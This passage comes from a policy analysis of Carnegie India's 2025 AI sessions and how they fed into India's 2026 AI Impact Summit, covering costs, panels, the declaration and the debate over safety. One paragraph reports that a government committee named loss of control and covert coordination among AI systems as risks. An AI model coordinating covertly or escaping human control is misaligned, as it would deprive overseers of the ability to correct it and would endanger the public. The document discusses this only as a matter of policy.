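| 100 million | 1 | ₹36.5 billion | 35% |
| 500 million | 5 | ₹912.5 billion | 880% |

The government could therefore afford a farmers' advice service with 10 million daily users, but this budget would not cover free AI for half a billion people. Users, advertisers or companies would have to pay for that. Voice services could cost more than the table shows, because one spoken question may need separate models to recognise the speech, translate it, find an answer and read it aloud. At one rupee per step, the question would cost four rupees.

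A price of one rupee per inference looks achievable for simple tasks. According to the Press Information Bureau, high-end computing through the mission would cost ₹150 an hour before subsidy. A chip rented at that rate would have to complete 150 inferences an hour, or one every 24 seconds, to cover its rent. A chip running a small model can work far faster. Long answers from a large model are harder to provide at that price, and the provider also has to pay for staff, software and the hours when the chip is idle.

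In a conversation afterwards with Janka Oertel of the European Council on Foreign Relations, Nilekani raised bias, inaccuracy and exclusion as problems with AI models. He also praised DeepSeek as an example of frugal innovation. However, a smaller model costs less to run but may make more mistakes, and he expected mistakes to hold back adoption. His preference for narrow uses is a sensible way to ease this trade-off, since a small model can do one task well.

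### Access, harmonised rules and jobs

Later on 11 April, the panel "The Promise of Artificial Intelligence" returned to bias and access. Singh sat on the panel with Stefan Schnorr of Germany's digital ministry, Shalini Kapoor of the EkStep Foundation and four people from summit partners: Sebastian Niles of Salesforce, Sandeep Aurora of Microsoft, Aditi Jha of LinkedIn (owned by Microsoft) and Rohit Chauhan of Tata Consultancy Services. The panelists wanted more people to have access to AI and developers to have safety tools to help them remove bias.

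It also called for countries to harmonise their rules, and cited the EU's AI Act and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct as examples. The AI Act is binding law with fines, while the Hiroshima code is a set of voluntary commitments that the G7 countries drew up for developers of advanced AI, so governments would get very different protections depending on which they harmonised around. Companies that sell in many countries, as all four on the panel do, gain from a single set of rules whichever model governments choose. Smaller countries may gain too, since a developer is more likely to follow one common standard than dozens of local ones. India has since moved closer to the voluntary approach.

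Panellists cited data predicting significant job losses by 2030, especially from AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Carnegie India gives neither the figure nor its source. The panel recommended investing early in retraining, focused on skills that AI can add to, but the summary does not record who would pay or what would happen to workers whose new jobs were also automated.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, argued for common rules from a different starting point. In a video message he warned that separate national approaches could widen the gap between countries and leave the Global South on the margins. He set out five principles for governing AI:

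- inclusivity
- the public interest
- responsible handling of data
- collaboration among governments, companies and civil society
- alignment with the UN Charter, human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals

Gill also called the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, a pivotal milestone. His five principles are broad enough for almost any government to accept, which helps build agreement but leaves the difficult choices unresolved. He put more hope in institutions, and welcomed plans for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. In August 2025, member states agreed on how the panel and the dialogue would work.

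### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity panel came closest to discussing the dangers that governments first created safety institutes to address. Its speakers included India's national cybersecurity coordinator M. U. Nair, German and Dutch cyber diplomats, Katherine Prizeman of the UN's disarmament office, and specialists from Google and Mastercard. They agreed that AI finds threats faster and more accurately. They also warned of deepfakes, AI-written phishing messages and malware that operates by itself, and thought AI was making cyberterrorism possible for people with less technical skill.

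The panel favoured international norms about behaviour over norms specific to AI. A norm against attacking hospitals, for instance, applies whether the attacker uses an AI agent or a hand-written program, and remains relevant as the technology changes. Panellists accepted that voluntary norms might work less well than binding ones but thought they could still set a standard for states. They also wanted organisations to plan for rapid recovery, since no defence will stop every attack.

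This approach is limited because criminals ignore norms about behaviour, and such norms place no duty on the company that released a model capable of finding the weakness. In its recommendations, which Carnegie India printed under the wrong heading, "Future of DPI", the panel also departed from neutrality by asking for technical standards, such as watermarks, to mark AI-generated content. That exception is probably reasonable. MeitY's committee later also supported such standards, but noted that malicious users can get around them.

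Carnegie India's summary cites a 2024 UN resolution on safe AI, "adopted by 120 countries", as evidence that countries can still cooperate. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, and about 120 is the number of countries that sponsored it. The resolution covers only non-military uses, so it is weak evidence of agreement on cyber conflict.

### What this view of safety left out

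In most of these sessions, speakers treated safety as a matter of bias, trust and careful use. Carnegie India records no discussion of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or of losing control of an AI system, or of special duties for the developers of the most powerful models. Its summaries are short, so someone may have raised these subjects, but none of them appears in the recommendations. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair of the group drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, was on the panel about the India AI Impact Summit and would have known them well.

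The same change was under way in the intergovernmental summits. *From Safety to Impact* (Singh, 2026) described how their focus moved from the extreme risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park to adoption and development in New Delhi. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was more concerned, observing in its *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* that official attention was still moving away from frontier AI even as company executives spoke of reaching human-level systems soon.

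The case for India's priorities is that a country that mostly uses foreign models faces different risks first. Chaudhuri made this argument in December 2025, contrasting American and Chinese debates about superintelligence with India's focus on what AI does for people now, according to an ANI report in Lokmat Times (2025). A welfare office that wrongly refuses someone's claim does immediate harm, and an Indian regulator can act on it. India has much less power over how a company in California trains its next model. India could also rely on foreign institutes for the most expensive tests and spend its own money on languages and conditions that those institutes are unlikely to study.

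Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found India's message about safe AI compelling but warned that India might not be careful enough even about deployment. A model that forecasts for small farmers may be built to minimise its average error, but a farmer can lose a season's income to one confident but wrong forecast. Ray therefore wanted safety to be part of the design from the start. Removing bias would not prevent such errors, because a forecast can be equally wrong for everyone.

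MeitY's committee went further than the summit had, naming loss of control as one of six main risks and considering the possibility that AI systems might coordinate covertly. Its remedies included human review of critical decisions, audit trails, and automatic circuit breakers where people cannot react in time. The government also rejected the charge that the guidelines were lax, stating through the Press Information Bureau (2025) that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems".

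But these safeguards mainly concern how an organisation uses AI, and the committee proposed no compulsory tests before the release of a very capable model. It also wanted India to assess risk from evidence of actual harm. This approach works for common mistakes, which regulators can count and correct, but it works badly for rare disasters because regulators would have no such evidence until one happened.

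Being a user of AI is a good reason for India to start with bias and reliability, particularly while its institute is small. It is a weaker reason to leave out dangerous capabilities, because a model trained abroad can still help someone attack an Indian bank or power grid. India is also becoming a developer. By August 2025 the IndiaAI Mission was helping four start-ups build national models, and Indian authorities could set the testing requirements for those models.

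## From the summit to the India AI Impact Summit

Prime Minister Modi announced in Paris in February 2025 that India would host the next intergovernmental AI summit. Two months later, Carnegie India's agenda still called it "India's AI Summit" and gave an expected date of late 2025 or early 2026. MeitY, the ministry in charge, did not ask the public for ideas until June, so the three April sessions on the AI summit came early enough to affect the ministry's plans.

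### Three sessions in April

The closed brainstorming meeting on 10 April had the title "India's AI Summit: From Action to Impact", an allusion to the Paris meeting, which France had called the AI Action Summit. Participants wanted India's summit to have tangible results and to involve small businesses, smaller Indian cities and other countries of the Global South. Carnegie India lists five areas that they thought it should cover:

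- AI for agriculture, education and health
- ways to finance AI projects so that they last
- export controls, and how countries could still get fair access to technology
- AI governance based on dignity, development and real-world impact
- continuity with commitments from earlier summits

Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, gave his keynote two days later. He said that the AI summits had begun with concerns about safety and now focused more on tangible, positive results, and he wanted India to continue in that direction. He named access to compute, cost and talent as the main obstacles and wanted the summit to support start-ups. He also pointed to India's existing work, including more than 300 open datasets on AI Kosh, a government platform. He ended by calling for a summit where countries would share stories of AI that had made a difference.

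ThePrint's *‘Y2K moment, India looking to lead the global AI race’* (2025) quotes him as saying that regulation "should not be about guardrails that throttle opportunity" and should instead enable "meaningful, safe and wide-scale deployment". ThePrint attributes these words to his remarks at the summit, while IANS's *India looking to lead the global AI race* (2025) attributes them to an interview on the sidelines. He did not identify any rules that he thought would throttle opportunity.

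Krishnan was also wary of judging a summit by the investment it attracts. "If you chase investment numbers, you won't get enough conversions," he said, meaning that companies would turn too few of their promises into projects. When IANS asked about civil society and think tanks, he said the government wanted to include them, but he sometimes felt "we're spending more time consulting than doing".

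He then joined the panel "India's AI Summit: The Road Ahead" with Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, Sunil Abraham of Meta and Nitarshan Rajkumar. Verdier argued that innovation alone does not guarantee progress, and that governance must ensure AI meets "existential needs" such as health, agriculture and education. Verdier and Krishnan had similar uses in mind, but Verdier put more weight on governments steering AI towards them.

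Carnegie India attributes the other conclusions to the panel as a whole. Panellists wanted rules that enable deployment, and preferred measurable impact to symbolic investment. Both positions are close to what Krishnan told reporters. The panel also advised India to choose a few sectors instead of trying to cover every problem with AI, and to make sure that African countries took part.

Rajkumar's work on the EU's AI code made him the panellist closest to safety policy. Carnegie India attributes no particular view to him or to Abraham, and the two press reports quote only Krishnan, so these accounts do not show whether Rajkumar supported the narrower agenda or warned against it.

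### From consultation to working groups

MeitY held its public consultation from 6 to 30 June 2025. *Public Consultation* (2025), on MyGov, the government's site for public participation, already used the name "AI Impact Summit 2026" and promised a shift "from action to measurable impact". Members of the public suggested teaching AI in schools, using it to speed up court cases and linking it to traffic cameras.

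MeitY's phrase closely resembles the title of Carnegie India's closed meeting eight weeks earlier. This is the best evidence that the April summit influenced the later one, but the resemblance has other possible explanations. Krishnan spoke of "measurable impact" in April, so Carnegie India could have taken the idea from MeitY. "Impact" was also a natural next step after a Safety Summit and an Action Summit. The title of the closed meeting comes from a report that Carnegie India compiled afterwards, which already calls the government's event the "AI Impact Summit".

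By 30 July the government had scheduled the summit for February 2026, according to Suri (2025), in *India to Host AI Impact Summit 2026*. When MeitY unveiled the logo, it also named three themes, People, Planet and Progress, and seven tracks, as Saathee's *News Notes* reported. Each track had a working group:

- Human Capital, on skills and changing jobs
- Inclusion for Social Empowerment, on languages, cultures and excluded groups
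- Safe and Trusted AI
- Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency, on AI that uses less energy and money
- Science
- Democratising AI Resources, on access to compute, data and models
- AI for Economic Growth and Social Good

India chaired these groups jointly with about fourteen other countries, Krishnan said in CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025). Carnegie India was far from their only source of advice. At a press conference on 29 December, MeitY said it had received more than 600 responses from citizens and consulted more than 500 organisations. It had also held brainstorming sessions in cities including Oslo, Tokyo, New York and Paris, according to The Samikhsya's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on ‘Democratizing AI’*.

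### The December 2025 dialogue

Carnegie India and the Ministry of External Affairs held the Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue in New Delhi on 11 December 2025 as an official pre-summit event of the India AI Impact Summit. According to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* (2025), innovators described how people were using AI in agriculture, healthcare and education, and what made these projects hard to expand. Speakers also discussed access to compute, data quality and countries' digital readiness. Chaudhuri's remarks on superintelligence are also from this event.

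The dialogue fitted the government's agenda well but came too late to set it, because MeitY had already chosen the themes and tracks. At most, the speakers could have influenced the papers that the working groups were still writing. The economic growth group, for example, had a meeting scheduled in Lucknow for 12 January 2026, according to IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group*.

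The Indian Institute of Technology Madras and the IndiaAI Mission scheduled a pre-summit event on safe and trusted AI in Chennai for the same day as Carnegie India's dialogue. According to NeGD's notice, the programme included a closed working group meeting. Participants in that meeting could influence the summit's documents more directly than an audience in New Delhi could.

MeitY counted about 300 pre-summit events, including 57 across more than 25 countries. The Tony Blair Institute held a roundtable in London, and Qualcomm, one of the April summit's funders, ran a forum in Bengaluru. *Event Recap* (Omaar and Kertai, 2026) describes another event in Washington, sponsored by Google, on adoption, compute and governance. Several of these subjects overlapped with Carnegie India's, so an idea in the final documents that matches one of Carnegie India's could have come from many places.

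### What the February summit produced

The India AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) puts attendance at about 600,000, with delegations from more than 100 countries. This collection of essays comes from Carnegie India, the organisation whose influence is being assessed here.

The main diplomatic result was the New Delhi declaration, which follows the seven tracks. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the EU and the fund, apparently counting those two twice. Some governments joined after the meeting, and the total rose from 88 on 21 February to 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations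 join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris statement, endorsed the declaration, as did China and Russia. This breadth was a diplomatic success for India, but the declaration commits its signatories to very little. They mostly "take note of" or "recognize" voluntary projects, and they set no deadlines or spending targets.

One of the projects is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a non-binding framework for widening access to AI resources. Only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter itself. Another is the Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection of AI projects with measured results. Each entry describes what a project achieved, what it needed and whether others could copy it. According to its entry, Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms, is suitable for some African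 countries because of shared common-law traditions and modest costs, and courts there are now trying it.

The Commons is close to what Krishnan wanted in April, which was for countries to share stories of AI's impact. Singh and colleagues think it will need stable funding and people to check and update the entries. They also suggest including failed projects. That would make it much more useful to a government choosing what to buy, since a collection of successes alone doesn't show how often similar projects fail.

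Thirteen AI developers signed the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the Indian company Sarvam AI, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability*. The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems, so governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the two promises "safety commitments", although the first is mainly about economic evidence.

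Companies also announced more than $200 billion of investment. Two Indian groups account for $210 billion: Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. Krishnan's warning in April about chasing investment numbers applies to these pledges, since nobody will know for years how much the companies spend.

### Comparing the April recommendations with the results

The table covers Carnegie India's published recommendations for the summit and the five areas from the closed meeting, with overlapping points combined. "Earlier precedent" means the Paris summit, an earlier AI summit or existing Indian policy. The last column covers the New Delhi declaration and the company commitments.

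| April 2025 recommendation | Earlier precedent | 2026 track | 2026 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in health, farming and education | Yes: India's call in Paris for people-centred uses | Economic Growth and Social Good | Yes: Global AI Impact Commons |
| Include the Global South, small firms and regional voices | Yes: inclusion was a theme in Paris | Inclusion | Partly: wider access, but nothing specific on small firms |
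| Develop the workforce | Yes: Paris covered the future of work | Human Capital | Yes: voluntary principles on retraining |
| Align AI with climate goals | Yes: Paris covered sustainability | Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | Partly: voluntary principles on efficiency |
| Give countries fair access to technology | Yes: Paris and the IndiaAI Mission | Democratising AI Resources | Yes: voluntary charter |
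| Base governance on dignity and development | Yes: Paris covered human rights and inclusion | All three themes | Partly: development, but no mention of dignity |
| Advance voluntary company commitments | Yes: Seoul, 2024 | No specific track | Yes, but on usage data and languages |
| Set up an AI safety institute | Yes: India announced one in January 2025 | Safe and Trusted AI is the closest | No |
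| Continue earlier summits' commitments | Yes: India had signed the Paris statement | No specific track | No mention of earlier summits |
| Find sustainable ways to finance AI | Partly: India subsidised compute for its own users | No specific track | No |
| Address export controls | Unclear | No specific track | No |
| Set up AI sandboxes (controlled trials) | Unclear | No specific track | No |

Seven of the twelve recommendations reappear at least partly in the results, but all seven had a clear precedent. The three with little or no clear precedent, on finance, export controls and sandboxes, do not reappear. If the April discussions had strongly influenced the declaration, it would probably have included at least one of their less familiar ideas.

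The comparison is rough. Many of the recommendations are so broad that almost any AI summit in India would have matched them, and officials could have acted on an idea without putting it in the declaration. Some ideas also had little chance of being included. The United States, which endorsed the declaration, would have been unlikely to accept criticism of its own export controls.

Even a close match would not prove influence, because some of the officials planning the India AI Impact Summit had spoken in April. The April speakers included Krishnan, who led MeitY's work on the India AI Impact Summit; Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission; and Debjani Ghosh, who became India's co-chair of the working group on economic growth, which produced the Global AI Impact Commons. They may have learned from the other participants, but they could equally have told them what the government already intended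 to do, as Krishnan clearly did in his keynote.

Carnegie India itself offers only modest evidence of the summit's influence. Nidhi Singh's essay on how the AI summits developed, in the Singh and colleagues collection, does not mention the Global Technology Summit. The April sessions most likely gave MeitY an early chance to test its ideas on companies, foreign officials and researchers. They probably reinforced its emphasis on practical results, but MeitY would very likely have chosen that emphasis anyway.

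The climate recommendation also shows that a match can mean little in practice. The declaration supports energy-efficient AI, but the same summit attracted pledges for a huge expansion of data centres. Singh and colleagues report an estimate that Indian data centres' water use will rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030, and criticise the lack of binding sustainability rules.

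### Did safety get too little room?

The main criticism of the India AI Impact Summit is that it neglected safety, particularly the risks of the most advanced models. In the same collection, Tejas Bharadwaj counted references to "AI safety" in the four summits' declarations and found fifteen at Bletchley Park, fourteen in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration refers instead to "secure and trusted AI".

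The change of wording seems deliberate. One track was called "Safe and Trusted AI", and its working group proposed an "AI Safety Commons" to share tools for testing AI systems. The declaration has a section on "Secure and Trusted AI" and welcomes a "Trusted AI Commons", which appears to be the same project.

Counting words is a crude measure of attention to safety, because a government can test a dangerous model under the heading of security. Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their institutes in 2025 but continued to test models for national security risks. The company commitments are better evidence for the critics. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess severe risks from their models and to set limits beyond which they would not release them, and the New Delhi commitments contain nothing comparable. Better testing in more languages can still make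 models safer, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Swahili.

Krishnan had accepted the basic point two months before the summit. He told CSIS that the organisers had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety and other issues" to focus on what AI could do for human development. He said Modi wanted people to approach AI with optimism instead of fear. He thought poorer countries had more to gain from AI because they could use it to make up for shortages of doctors and teachers. He also said India would regulate later if it needed to.

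The organisers still wanted to address AI's risks. Krishnan said the summit should limit AI's negative effects as well as increase its benefits. At the summit's research symposium, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called for concrete measures to keep AI systems safe and trustworthy, according to The Asia Group's *India AI Impact Summit*. MeitY could also cite the Safe and Trusted AI track and the planned collection of testing tools as efforts to reduce those risks.

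This is a good response to the charge that India had no interest in safety, but it does not answer the narrower criticism. A summit can promote AI in hospitals and also ask developers to test their strongest models for dangerous capabilities. The organisers might reply that stronger language would have lost them signatures, and the US position gives this some support, since its delegation in New Delhi rejected any global governance of AI. But a stronger passage on dangerous models might not have deterred Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris partly because the statement there did too little about national security.

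Bharadwaj hopes that Switzerland, the next host, will take up the testing of AI models as a topic. He suggests discussing an international scientific institution, similar to the physics laboratory CERN, that could audit models independently. Such testing is expensive, and mostly large companies and state-backed institutes can do it. A shared institution would let developing countries check the foreign models they depend on, which would advance India's aim of wider access and address the critics' concern about safety.
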